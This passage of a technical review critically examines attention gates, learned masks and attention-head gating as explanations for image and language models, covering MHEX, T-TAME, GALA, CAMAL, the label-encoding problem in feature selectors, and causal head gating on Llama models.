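| PathMNIST, area-weighted drop | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.060 | – |
| BloodMNIST, average drop | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.784 | – |
| BloodMNIST, soft drop | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.508 | – |
| BloodMNIST, area-weighted drop | 0.189 | 0.111 | 0.081 | – |
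| AG News, average drop | 0.125 | – | – | 0.266 |

On PathMNIST, masking the regions highlighted by MHEX lowered confidence nearly three times as much as masking those highlighted by Grad-CAM. But MHEX maps are often broad, and masking more of an image usually lowers confidence more. With the area weighting, MHEX's lead shrinks to 9%. Sun and Liò do not report how much of each image each method's maps covered, or how much confidence falls when a random region of the same size is masked.

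On BloodMNIST, MHEX has a clear advantage only on the area-weighted metric. Sun and Liò set the ideal explanation size for this metric at 25% of the image, but the right size depends on the image and the model. A classifier that recognises smooth muscle by its texture might use an entire tissue image, and the metric would penalise a map that correctly showed this.

The AG News comparison avoids the problem by masking the top 10% of tokens for both methods. Masking SHAP's tokens lowered BERT's confidence more than twice as much as masking MHEX's. BERT's pretraining also included the mask token, so these inputs were closer to its training data than blanked-out images are to an image classifier's.

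Sun and Liò suggest that SHAP does well on this test because it is also based on the effect of leaving features out. That is a fair reason for caution when comparing the two scores, but SHAP was still better at finding the tokens whose removal affected the prediction.

Deletion and insertion curves also compare equal numbers of pixels. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, deleting pixels in MHEX's order lowered confidence faster than deleting them in Grad-CAM's order. This is probably the best evidence for the image maps. In the insertion test, however, confidence recovered more slowly with MHEX. Sun and Liò attribute this to MHEX's broader maps, although *Making Sense of Dependence* reported that insertion tends to favour spread-out maps. Sun and Liò inserted the pixels into a blank image instead of a blurred one, which may have created misleading shapes.

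The compared maps may also explain different networks. The paper does not state whether Grad-CAM ran on the network with MHEX or on an ordinary ResNet, and one set of comparison pictures has a column labeled only "ResNet". If the networks differed, a larger drop could come from a network's greater sensitivity to masking rather than from a better map. Running Grad-CAM on the network with MHEX would remove this doubt.

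Sun and Liò also tried to estimate a map's quality without masking. For each W₁, they compared the gradient from its own head's loss with the gradient from the next head's loss, expecting better maps where the two agreed. On PathMNIST, this agreement correlated weakly with the soft drop, at 0.06 to 0.17. The correlations are statistically significant because the validation set contains about 10,000 images, but even the highest accounts for only 3% of the variation in soft drop.

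### The gate was not tested alone

None of these results isolates the effect of the gate. The accuracy comparisons add the gate and the prediction heads at the same time, so the extra losses could improve accuracy even if the gate did nothing. The masking tests evaluate maps made from the heads.

In their practical guidelines, Sun and Liò write that the gate is not strictly necessary, but that early heads become much less confident without it. They also tried separating the gate from the map by using W₂ alone as the equivalent matrix. This sometimes produced cleaner maps, again with much lower confidence. They give no numbers for either change and do not say how it affected the network's final accuracy.

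Training one network with only the gates and another with only the heads would show what each contributes. Replacing a trained network's gate values with their averages over many images would show whether the values computed for each image affect its prediction.

### A redesigned gate for U-Nets

No independent group appears to have replicated MHEX. A month after the original paper, Sun and Liò (2025), in *EU-Nets*, adapted it for segmentation under the name MHEX+. The new version computes

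Y = ReLU(Conv₁(X))

gated output = sigmoid(Y) · Y

class scores = Conv₂(Y)

where Conv₁ and Conv₂ are convolutions. Each location and channel now has its own gate value. Because Y is never negative, the gate value is never below 0.5. A Y of 1 becomes 0.73 and a Y of 3 becomes 2.86, so the gate reduces small values proportionally more than large ones. But it depends only on the number that it multiplies, so it provides no separate estimate of that number's importance.

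The map again bypasses the gate. It merges Conv₁ and Conv₂ into one "equivalent" convolution, although a ReLU now separates them. If Conv₁ outputs −2 and the next weight is 3, the head receives 0 from that feature, while the merged convolution gives −6. In the original MHEX, the ReLU came before both matrices, so merging them was exact.

The accuracy test is better designed than the original one. Sun and Liò trained four types of U-Net with and without MHEX+ on four datasets, using the same settings and five-fold cross-validation. They write that the networks with MHEX+ "consistently outperform" those without it, but the Dice score fell in 5 of the 16 comparisons. The largest fall was from 89.56% to 85.60%, when a U-Net with Transformer layers was used to outline the spleen.

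The largest gain, from 76.12% to 86.41% on heart scans, accounts for more than half of the total improvement across all 16 comparisons. Sun and Liò report that training had failed for that baseline, so they switched to a different loss. The average gain over the other 15 comparisons is about half a percentage point.

The maps address a weakness of earlier explanations for segmentation, which often only repeat the outline of the segmented object. For the spleen, MHEX+ also faintly highlights areas around the liver and kidneys, which Sun and Liò interpret as traces of how the network reached its decision. They compared the maps only by eye, but could have tested this interpretation by blanking out the liver and checking whether the spleen's outline changed.

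## Gates trained to explain or to match human attention

Three designs train the attention map directly instead of only training the network for accuracy. T-TAME learns masks that preserve the prediction of a frozen classifier, so its training signal comes from the classifier that the map should explain. GALA trains gates to match the places where people click, and CAMAL trains heatmaps to match the outlines of objects. Both rely on human markings, so successful training shows that their maps agree with people but doesn't show whether the maps faithfully explain the network's predictions.

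### A mask that preserves the prediction

In *T-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024) attach a small attention module to a classifier whose weights stay fixed. They tested it on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 (a Transformer that cuts each image into 196 patches), all already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The module reads the feature maps of three later layers. For the Transformer, it first arranges the 196 patch vectors in a 14 by 14 grid. It then computes the maps in three steps:

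1. For each layer, a learned matrix mixes the channels at every location. The module adds the original features back and applies a ReLU.
2. The module enlarges the smaller grids to the size of the largest and stacks all the channels.
3. Another learned matrix turns the channels at each location into 1,000 scores, and a sigmoid converts these to values between 0 and 1.

The result is a separate map for every class, which an SE gate or the spatial gate in CBAM cannot provide. During training, the module takes the map for the class that the classifier predicted, multiplies the photograph by it, and runs the masked photograph through the classifier again. If m stands for the map's values, the loss is

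loss = 1.5 × prediction error on the masked photograph + 2 × (mean of m^0.3 + 0.005 × roughness)

The prediction error compares the new output with the classifier's original prediction rather than the true label, so the module also learns to explain the classifier's mistakes. Without the other terms, the module could leave the whole photograph visible. The term m^0.3 penalises visible area. The penalty is 1 for a value of 1, 0.50 for 0.1 and 0.25 for 0.01, so the module reduces it most by pushing low values all the way to zero. Roughness measures the squared differences between neighbouring cells.

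To teach the module to distinguish classes, Ntrougkas and colleagues also apply the area and roughness penalties to the maps of some randomly chosen classes. But they mask the photograph only with the predicted class's map, so if the classifier labels a bird as a spoonbill, training does not check whether the "flamingo" map for that photograph preserves any evidence of a flamingo. The paper still uses such maps to compare a classifier's first and second choices.

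For the convolutional networks, the module masks the photograph before standardising its colours, which turns hidden areas black. For the Transformer, it standardises the colours first, which turns hidden areas the average colour of the dataset. When Ntrougkas and colleagues used the Transformer's order for ResNet-50, the loss of confidence with half of the pixels visible rose from 28% to 74%.

### Scores against Grad-CAM and random masks

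Ntrougkas and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 photographs. Their main measure is the average drop in confidence, which Sun and Liò also used for MHEX. Here, though, the test *keeps* the highlighted pixels, so a small drop is good. A map that highlights everything would cause no drop, so they repeated the test with only the top 50% or 15% of pixels.

They also removed the top pixels, in steps from 10% to 90%, and averaged the remaining confidence. For this test they used ROAD, a procedure that replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates so that the outline of the hole is hard to see. Lower numbers are better throughout the table. Score-CAM tries out the feature maps of the last layer as masks, and RISE tries out thousands of random masks:

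| Network and test | T-TAME | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, top 50% kept | 36.5% | 58.7% | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| VGG-16, top 15% kept | 73.3% | 84.2% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| VGG-16, top pixels removed | 17.7% | 21.4% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| ResNet-50, top 50% kept | 27.9% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-50, top 15% kept | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| ResNet-50, top pixels removed | 25.8% | 26.0% | 28.7% | 23.8% |
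| ViT-B-16, top 50% kept | 23.6% | 40.7% | 44.2% | 31.9% |
| ViT-B-16, top 15% kept | 72.9% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-B-16, top pixels removed | 26.5% | 29.3% | 35.0% | 38.8% |

T-TAME did best in most rows, and it needs only one pass through the network, while RISE needs 4,000 to 8,000. Its advantage over Grad-CAM, which is also fast, is large for VGG-16 but very small for ResNet-50. With 15% of the pixels, T-TAME and Grad-CAM are also practically equal on the Transformer.

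The tests that keep pixels favour T-TAME somewhat, because its training loss rewards nearly the same thing and Ntrougkas and colleagues tuned its settings on the 15% version. The removal test is more independent, and T-TAME led on it for two of the three networks.

They also checked whether the maps depend on the classifier by randomizing its layers one by one, starting with the output layer, and observing how the map for one photograph changed. Randomizing the output layer alone is a weak test of T-TAME. The module takes input only from earlier layers, so all 1,000 class maps stay the same, and the displayed map changes only if the classifier predicts a different class. As with an ordinary gate, only training links the maps to the last layer, though T-TAME's training at least measures how the whole classifier responds to the map.

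### Gates trained on human clicks

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected their training signal from an online game called ClickMe. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with its label and painted over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A network received only an enlarged version of the painted parts, and the player scored points if the network recognised the object within seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They usually painted the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles.

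A separate experiment confirmed that these regions are informative for people. Participants had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, and they reached their best performance when they could see only the 6% of pixels that players had painted most.

The gate, called GALA, combines a channel gate with a spatial one. A Squeeze-and-Excitation branch computes a score g for each channel, and a second branch computes a score s for each location. The gate value for one channel at one location is

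A = tanh(a(g + s) + m · g · s)

where a and m are learned separately for each channel. Because tanh ranges from −1 to 1, the gate can reverse a feature's sign as well as shrink it. With a = m = 0.5 and s = 1, a channel score of 1 gives a gate value of 0.91, while a channel score of −1 gives −0.46.

Linsley and colleagues put six of these gates into a ResNet-50 and added a loss term that penalizes the distance between the gate values and the players' map. The players' map has one number per location, so they first combine the gate values at each location by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This discards the signs, so two channels with gate values of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.27, as do two with −0.9 and −0.9. A bright spot in the resulting map can therefore mean that the gate passes the features there almost unchanged or that it reverses them.

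The table shows results for networks trained from scratch on the ClickMe photographs. Agreement is the correlation between a network's map and a player's map, as a percentage of the correlation between two players' maps. Agreement between maps of two unrelated photographs would be about 31%.

| Network | Classification error | Agreement with players |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on clicks, no gates | 61.3% | 31.2% |
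| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 66.2% | 64.4% |
| GALA, no clicks | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| GALA trained on boxes around the clicks | 58.1% | 76.4% |
| GALA trained on clicks | 49.3% | 88.6% |

Training on clicks improved both accuracy and agreement with human attention, but the two do not always improve together. Training on boxes raised agreement by 12 points but made the network less accurate. Squeeze-and-Excitation matched the agreement of GALA trained without clicks, but its error was 12 points higher.

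The accuracy benefit was also smaller with more data. On the full ImageNet training set, where about one photograph in six had a ClickMe map, training with these maps reduced GALA's error from 27.3% to 26.2%.

The agreement carried over to new pictures. On 2,055 photographs from COCO, a dataset with outlined objects, click training raised the overlap between the map and the object from 3% to 26% of their combined area.

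None of this tests whether the maps are faithful. The experiment with 6% of the pixels measured what people need, and Linsley and colleagues do not report running it on the network. The gates also act inside residual blocks, so features can bypass them. There is some indirect evidence that training changed what the network uses. Gradient maps, which don't depend on reading the gate values, shifted from whole bodies and their surroundings to faces, tyres and headlights, though Linsley and colleagues judged this shift by eye.

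### Heatmaps trained on object outlines

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, do report a removal test. CAMAL adds no gate to the network. During training, it computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class and compares it with a segmentation mask, which marks every pixel of the object. The loss is

loss = classification error + (average heat outside the object − average heat inside it)

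The second term is the heatmap's average value outside the object minus its average value inside. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.2, the term is 0.1. If training changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, it falls to −0.7. Earlier methods penalised only the heat outside the object, so a heatmap of zeros would avoid the penalty.

Most of those methods also lacked reliable outlines of the object. They took their target regions from the heatmaps of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These heatmaps can miss parts of the object or highlight the background.

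Hundal and colleagues trained six networks, including ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 and a hybrid of convolutions and attention called MaxViT, on three datasets. The table shows the range across the six networks of the average overlap between heatmap and object:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CLIP regions | CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI, breast ultrasound | 2–14% | 2–3% | 34–44% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 4–11% | 3–5% | 67–80% |
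| Oxford Flower | 2–10% | 5–13% | 70–81% |

They then removed pixels in the order given by each network's own heatmap, and in a second test inserted them into a blank image. Across all networks and datasets, the area under the removal curve was 39% smaller with CAMAL than with CLIP regions, and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% larger. The paper's summary cites this comparison. Compared with ordinary training, the removal area was only 13.6% smaller and the insertion area only 6.4% larger.

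Setting CAMAL's scores to 1 makes the three kinds of training easier to compare. The numbers are approximate because Hundal and colleagues trained CAMAL separately for each comparison:

| Training | Removal (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CAMAL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| CLIP regions | 1.64 | 0.74 |

Training on CLIP's regions apparently made the heatmaps much less faithful than no supervision did. Ordinary heatmaps barely overlapped with the objects but came fairly close to CAMAL's in these tests, so CAMAL's huge improvement in overlap brought only a modest improvement in faithfulness.

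Accuracy does not indicate the quality of the heatmaps either. CAMAL had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, but higher than CLIP-guided training in only half of them, even though the CLIP-guided heatmaps were far worse. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of supervision may be better maps rather than better predictions. CAMAL lengthened training by up to 73%.

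### When matching people makes a map faithful

If a network uses the road to recognise cars, changing only its heatmap to match the regions people consider important would make the heatmap more plausible but less faithful. GALA and CAMAL change the network as well as the heatmap. If the network learns to rely on the car, a heatmap that highlights the car is both plausible and faithful.

The same training signal can also succeed without that change. Earlier layers can copy the evidence about the road into the cells of the feature map that lie over the car, much as a recurrent encoder copies a word's information to its neighbours. Suppose that a network's score for "car" is 4, of which 1 comes from the car and 3 from the road. There are two ways to move the heat to the car:

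| Network | Heat on car | Heat on road | Drop when the car is blanked out | Drop when the road is blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on outlines | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Learns to rely on the car | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Copies road evidence to the car's cells | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The copying network's heatmap agrees best with people's, but the network still depends on the road. Only blanking out parts of the photograph can distinguish the two outcomes. Pruthi and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in text classifiers, which kept using pronouns after training had removed nearly all attention from those words.

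Removing the pixels highlighted by CAMAL's heatmaps lowered the networks' confidence, which is evidence that copying does not fully explain the results. But it does not show that the networks learned to rely more on the objects. The ordinary networks may have relied on them just as much, while their heatmaps located the evidence poorly. Removing the outlined object from the photographs given to both networks would settle this. If confidence fell equally in both, CAMAL would have improved the heatmap without making the network rely more on the object.

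### Masks that encode the answer

A learned mask can also carry information in its shape. Take a selector that chooses which pixels to show and a predictor that must name the animal from those pixels alone. They train together to tell cats from dogs, with a penalty for each pixel shown. The selector has access to the whole photograph, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it on by its choice of pixel:

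| Photograph | Pixel shown | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Top left corner | 100% cat | 50% cat |
| Dog | Top right corner | 100% dog | 50% dog |

The selected corners contain only wallpaper, but the predictor trained with the selector is always right because it has learned which animal each corner stands for. A user who saw the mask would wrongly conclude that the wallpaper indicates the animal.

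Jethani and colleagues proved that training a feature selector jointly with a classifier favours selectors that encode the label in their choice of features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution shows the classifier at most one feature. The L2X method learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

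Retraining a new predictor on the masked images, as in ROAR, does not expose the code, since the new predictor can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, regardless of the input. These masks contain no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible values. The evaluator then classifies the inputs masked by the selector. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, the selector's masks probably contained a code.

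For comparison, they built REAL-X, a selector trained with a predictor that learns only from random masks. INVASE is another method that trains both parts together:

| Selector | Digits: own predictor | Digits: EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays with two possible labels, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the masks for 50 X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first, though their rankings measure how plausible the masks looked to them.

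A code can also hide a feature that matters. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can replace the temperature with zero on warm days and leave it unchanged on colder ones. The predictor learns that zero means warm, so it forecasts sales perfectly, but the explanation marks temperature as irrelevant on every warm day.

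They tested this with synthetic data in which one feature determines which of the others matter. INVASE marked that feature as important in only about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X always found it. Another remedy, from Ellinson and colleagues, still trains both parts together but replaces hidden values with random values of the same feature from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily recognise a hidden one. Their method also found the feature in 100% of cases in a typical run.

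EVAL-X's random masks keep about half of the 784 pixels in a digit, so the evaluator hardly ever trains on a single pixel, and this may account for some of L2X's collapse. EVAL-X can also miss explanations that encode the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that were built using only the predicted label from the model. With ten words per review, the evaluator still reached 83.7% accuracy, too high for the test to flag them, because words typical of positive reviews predict a positive label whether or not the model used them.

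In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a more general criterion based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if the choice of features adds information about the label beyond what the features' values provide.

### Which designs are exposed

T-TAME avoids the main danger because its classifier is frozen and cannot learn a code. The module can still use associations that the classifier already has. If the classifier associates oval shapes with balloons, the module could learn to cut an oval opening whenever the prediction is "balloon". Masking raised ResNet-50's confidence in 54% of the test photographs. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of confusing background, but a mask shape that the classifier associates with the predicted class would also raise confidence.

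Mask shape is unlikely to explain T-TAME's good removal scores on VGG-16 and the Transformer, because the coarse grid limits the shapes the module can produce and the ROAD test hides the outline of removed areas. Applying one photograph's mask to an unrelated photograph would test this directly. If confidence in the first photograph's class rose, the shape itself would be providing evidence for that class.

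GALA trains its gates and classifier together, so later layers could learn to infer the class from the pattern of gate values. The players' maps encourage patterns that differ by class, since an animal's face and a car's wheels have different shapes. However, GALA has no penalty for letting features through, and its residual connections carry features past the gates, so encoding the class in the gate values would help the network little. It would help the evidence selectors for pathology slides more, because they also train with their classifier but are penalised for keeping many patches.

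CAMAL does not mask anything during training, so it cannot learn to pass the classifier a code through a mask. Mask shape can still affect its evaluation. CAMAL's heatmaps follow the object's outline closely, so inserting the top pixels into a blank image produces a silhouette of the flower or cat, which may raise confidence by itself. In the removal test, a cat-shaped hole may instead keep confidence in "cat" high and make CAMAL look worse, so mask shape is a less likely explanation for its 13.6% improvement there.

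## Learned gates on the attention heads of language models

A gate can also scale the whole output of an attention head in a Transformer. The gates in this section have one value per head, which stays the same for every input, so they cannot explain a single prediction. But they can show which heads a model needs for a task such as translation or arithmetic. Researchers fit these gates to models that are already trained. Some developers instead build gates into a language model and train both together.

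### Pruning a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used gates to find out how many heads a translation model needs. In their model, an encoder with 48 heads processes the English sentence, and a decoder writes the translation. The decoder has 48 heads that attend to its own output and 48 that attend to the encoder.

To remove heads completely, the training loss should penalise the number of heads whose gates are not zero. But that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to follow. Voita and colleagues made the gates random instead. For each batch of training sentences, they drew every gate value from a distribution that extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clipped it to that range. A draw of −0.04 becomes exactly 0, and a draw of 1.03 becomes exactly 1. The probability that a gate is not zero does change smoothly, so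 the loss can include it:

loss = translation error + λ × Σ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

Three heads with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 count as 1.5 heads, and a larger λ removes more heads. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates could be deleted.

Voita and colleagues first gated only the encoder, and continued to train it while keeping the decoder fixed. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full English–Russian model. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, four heads came within 0.25. They then gated all 144 heads, and also trained models from scratch with the same heads that had survived:

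| Heads kept (WMT) | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The models trained from scratch did worse, so the extra heads seem to help a model learn even if the finished model can do without them.

Many of the surviving encoder heads had a recognisable function. Positional heads gave their highest weight to the word just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words such as a verb and its object. At verbs, the best of these heads gave its highest weight to the object 78% of the time, while always choosing the most common position would find the object 41% of the time. Another head, in the first layer, pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. The subtitle model still had heads with each of these functions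 when only 17 encoder heads were left.

Voita and colleagues conclude that the specialised heads are the most important. They also applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the model before pruning, and positional heads and the rare-word head ranked highly, which supports this conclusion. The pruning results are weaker evidence about the original model because the encoder kept learning while heads were removed. When few heads were left, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. A head may therefore survive because of a function it took over during pruning.

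### One gate per head on a frozen model

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing the model and training only the gates. Each gate multiplies its head's output just before the layer combines the heads. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so the method adds only 1,024 numbers, which take minutes to fit.

Channel gates are hard to compare because later layers can learn larger weights that compensate for a low gate value. Freezing the language model's weights also prevents this. The head gates are the same for every input, so they cannot encode each input's answer, as a learned mask over an image can.

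The fitting needs only a set of texts in which the model should predict the next tokens, such as questions with worked answers. If sᵢ is the score that a sigmoid turns into head *i*'s gate value, the loss is

loss = −Σ log p(correct tokens) − λ Σ sᵢ

The first term opens gates on heads that help the model predict the text and closes gates on heads that make its predictions worse. The second term weakly pushes all the gates towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative. Nam and colleagues clip the scores in this term so that it cannot outweigh the prediction error.

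Without the second term, a gate might be open because the head matters, or only because it started open and nothing pushed it to close. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates with λ = 0 first, then run two separate fits from the resulting values. One fit pushes the gates open and produces the values G⁺, and the other pushes them closed and produces G⁻. Because both fits start from the same values, any difference between G⁺ and G⁻ comes from the pressure to open or close.

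Suppose the task is to choose between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Head A passes on that "keys" is plural, head B passes on that "cabinet" is singular, and head C keeps track of quotation marks. In this invented example, a positive push opens a gate and a negative push closes it:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the prediction error | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
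| Total push with pressure to open | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Resulting gate value, G⁺ | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Total push with pressure to close | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Resulting gate value, G⁻ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Facilitation, G⁻ | **0.97** | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Interference, 1 − G⁺ | 0.01 | **0.96** | 0.02 |
| Irrelevance, G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.96** |

Head A is facilitating because its gate stays open even under pressure to close. Head B is interfering because its gate stays closed even under pressure to open. Head C is irrelevant because its gate opens or closes according to the pressure. The gate of a head with a push of only +0.05 would do the same, so "irrelevant" includes heads that help a little.

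The formula for irrelevance comes from the paper's table of roles. The paper's running text swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in the formula, which would give all three heads a score of 0.01 or less. The documentation of the method's software package, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, contains a different mix-up. It defines an interfering head as one whose gate is open in one fit and closed in the other, but that is the pattern of head C.

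### Testing the three roles

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used three kinds of task (syntax, commonsense questions and mathematics) and ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

To test the roles, they started from the G⁺ values and closed the gates of the highest-scoring heads one after another. They compared the probability of the correct text with its probability when the same gates were open. Closing facilitating heads lowered the probability, closing irrelevant heads changed it very little, and closing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

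The definitions predict these effects, but part of the agreement comes from the fitting, which had already opened or closed each gate according to whether that reduced the prediction error. The test then started from the same G⁺ values. A head that interferes when some others are closed may not interfere in the ordinary model, where every head is active.

The next table shows the share of heads that scored at least 0.5 for each role:

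| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because it involves several steps of reasoning. The model also has to produce more kinds of output on the mathematics data, since it writes out its reasoning in English and formats equations. The scores had nearly the same distribution in all four models, so similar proportions of heads play each role. This does not mean that corresponding heads do the same job, since the models have different numbers of heads.

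Causal mediation analysis is a more independent check. Researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its output from an intact prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. For example, the intact prompt might give ten words with their opposites and ask for the opposite of an eleventh, while the corrupted prompt shuffles the ten answers. If restoring one head's output brings back the right answer, that head probably carries information about what the task is.

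On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, heads identified by mediation analysis had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest, both on six word-based tasks and on puzzles about abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 fits, which can inflate the scores, but they did this for every head. Many heads with high facilitation scores, however, had little effect in the mediation analysis. Nam and colleagues expected this because mediation analysis tests for a specific function, while gating can detect anything the task requires.

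### Different heads in different runs

The share of facilitating heads hides how much the selection changes from one seed to the next. The table gives the range over the four models:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten seeds | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten seeds | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
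| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Suppose that each fit for syntax marks 25.6% of the heads as facilitating. If every fit marked the same heads, the first two columns would both show 25.6%. If each fit chose heads at random, about 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten fits, and practically none in all ten. The real figures are much closer to the random case, although about 30% of heads were never facilitating, compared with 5% under a random choice. Mathematics has more heads that are facilitating in all ten fits than syntax does, while random choices would produce only about 0.2%.

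Redundancy can produce this pattern. If head D also passes on that "keys" is plural, the model needs only one of A and D. When training pushes the gates to close, the one that starts slightly lower may close first, and the model then depends on the head whose gate stays open. A can therefore be labeled facilitating and D irrelevant with one seed, and the reverse with another. Each label correctly describes the head's role among the heads active in that run, but not a permanent property of the head.

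Other research has found such substitutes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when the heads that normally supply a name in a sentence are missing. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), repeated searches of the same model found distinct sets of connections that supported the same behaviour about equally well. Sets from different seeds overlapped by about 20%, well above chance. The paper warns that researchers who try only a few seeds may mistake this overlap for a stable mechanism.

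Some of the variation may come from the method rather than the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates two explanations for unstable results. Either several sets of components account for the behaviour equally well, so even unlimited data could not single one out, or the method is noisy and more data would help. Nam and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe overlapping groups of heads that are each sufficient for the task. The high rates of interference are harder to explain by redundancy alone. More than half of the heads interfered with syntax in at least one seed, but almost none did so in all ten, so some of the heads labelled as interfering may reflect noise.

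A single fit is enough to find one set of heads that can do the task, but it is weak evidence of what a particular head does. It is safer to report how often a head is facilitating across many fits, and for which task. According to PyPI, the software fits ten sets of gates by default.

### Keeping one skill and removing another

Even a stable facilitating head may do any of several jobs. To find the opposite of a word from ten examples, a model has to work out what the examples have in common and also has to know the opposite. Causal head gating cannot tell which of these a head contributes to. Nam and colleagues therefore introduced a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates to two forms of the same task:

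loss = loss on the form to keep − loss on the form to forget

The first form of the prompt gives ten examples and no instruction. The second gives one example and an instruction, such as to generate the word with the opposite meaning. Both forms require the same knowledge of words, so the gate on a head that supplies this knowledge should stay open. The pressure on gates to close then removes heads that only the unwanted form needs.

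They fitted the gates on five of the six word tasks and tested them on the sixth. For forming plurals, gates fitted to preserve accuracy with examples and remove it with instructions lowered the first from 98% to 92% and the second from 98% to zero. Gates fitted to do the reverse lowered accuracy with examples to zero, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions, which they were meant to preserve, from 98% to 21%.

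The prompt form that the gates were meant to keep remained robust on four of the six tasks when it was examples and on three when it was instructions. Nam and colleagues conclude that the two skills may depend on separable heads, to a degree that varies with the task. The results on unseen tasks show that the gates did not just disable particular vocabulary. But the two prompts also differ in length and layout, so a head needed to process a long list of examples would look the same as one needed to infer a rule from it. Testing the gates on ten examples in a different layout, or on a long list that requires no inference, would help distinguish the two.

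### Gates for abstaining and for overconfidence

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, adapted the method to study why models answer questions that have no answer. They put gates on feed-forward layers as well as heads, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In place of the prediction error, they used a margin:

margin = highest score of any token that starts an answer − highest score of any token that starts an abstention

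Tokens such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown" count as the start of an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering rather than abstaining, and this matched what it then wrote in 97.6% of cases. The fitting objective rewards a high margin on answerable questions and a low margin on unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues dealt with instability by keeping only components that had the same role in at least 8 of 10 seeds, which left a median of 5.2% of each model's components. However, they had first narrowed each model to 72–87 candidates whose contributions differed most between the two kinds of question. This filter leaves far fewer interchangeable components that runs with different seeds could select, so the method is not necessarily more stable when it searches a whole model.

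They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if it stays closed under pressure to open. These names are easy to misread. In one of their examples, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model towards answering both, but they label it abstention-promoting because closing its gate improves the distinction between the two kinds of question.

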